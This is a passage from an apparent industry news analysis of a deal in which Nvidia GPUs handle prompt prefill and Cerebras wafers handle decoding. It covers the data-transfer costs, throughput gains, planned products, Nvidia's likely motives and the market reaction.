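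Later requests can require much less data transfer if both machines keep the keys and values they already have. A new test report of 4,000 tokens would produce about 0.4 GB of keys and values, which takes less than three milliseconds to send. The wafers would also have to send back the keys and values for the tokens they wrote, or the GPUs would have to recalculate them, because the GPUs need the whole conversation to process the next report.

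Moving prefill to GPUs also lets the same wafers serve more users. If wafers had been spending 40% of their time on prefill, they could now spend all their time on decoding and produce about 1.7 times as many tokens. This would ease Cerebras's two main shortages, memory and data-centre space. Nvidia says the combination produces more tokens per megawatt, but gives no figure in its summary of the deal. Operators can also move the GPUs to other work when fewer long prompts arrive.

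The partners planned to offer the system through Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026, and some customers had begun to install it in their own data centres. They planned versions with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 for 2027. They were also considering NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to its own.

Prior suggests that Nvidia would help Cerebras, even though Nvidia's own LPX does the same job as the wafer, because it would rather supply half the hardware for an AI agent than leave all of it to a rival. This is plausible, since Cerebras had already announced joint systems with AMD and AWS, and customers who wanted wafers could have bought the chips for prefill from another company. A shortage of LPX systems may also have been a reason, but that is a guess.

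Investors saw the agreement as good for Cerebras, whose shares rose about 26% that day. The agreement makes the wafers easier to sell to companies that already own Nvidia GPUs, but it weakens the case for Cerebras as a way to avoid Nvidia. If OpenAI uses the joint system for its part of the 750 megawatts, requests to a fast coding model will pass through Nvidia's chips before they reach a wafer, and OpenAI will need more Nvidia hardware as it adds Cerebras machines.
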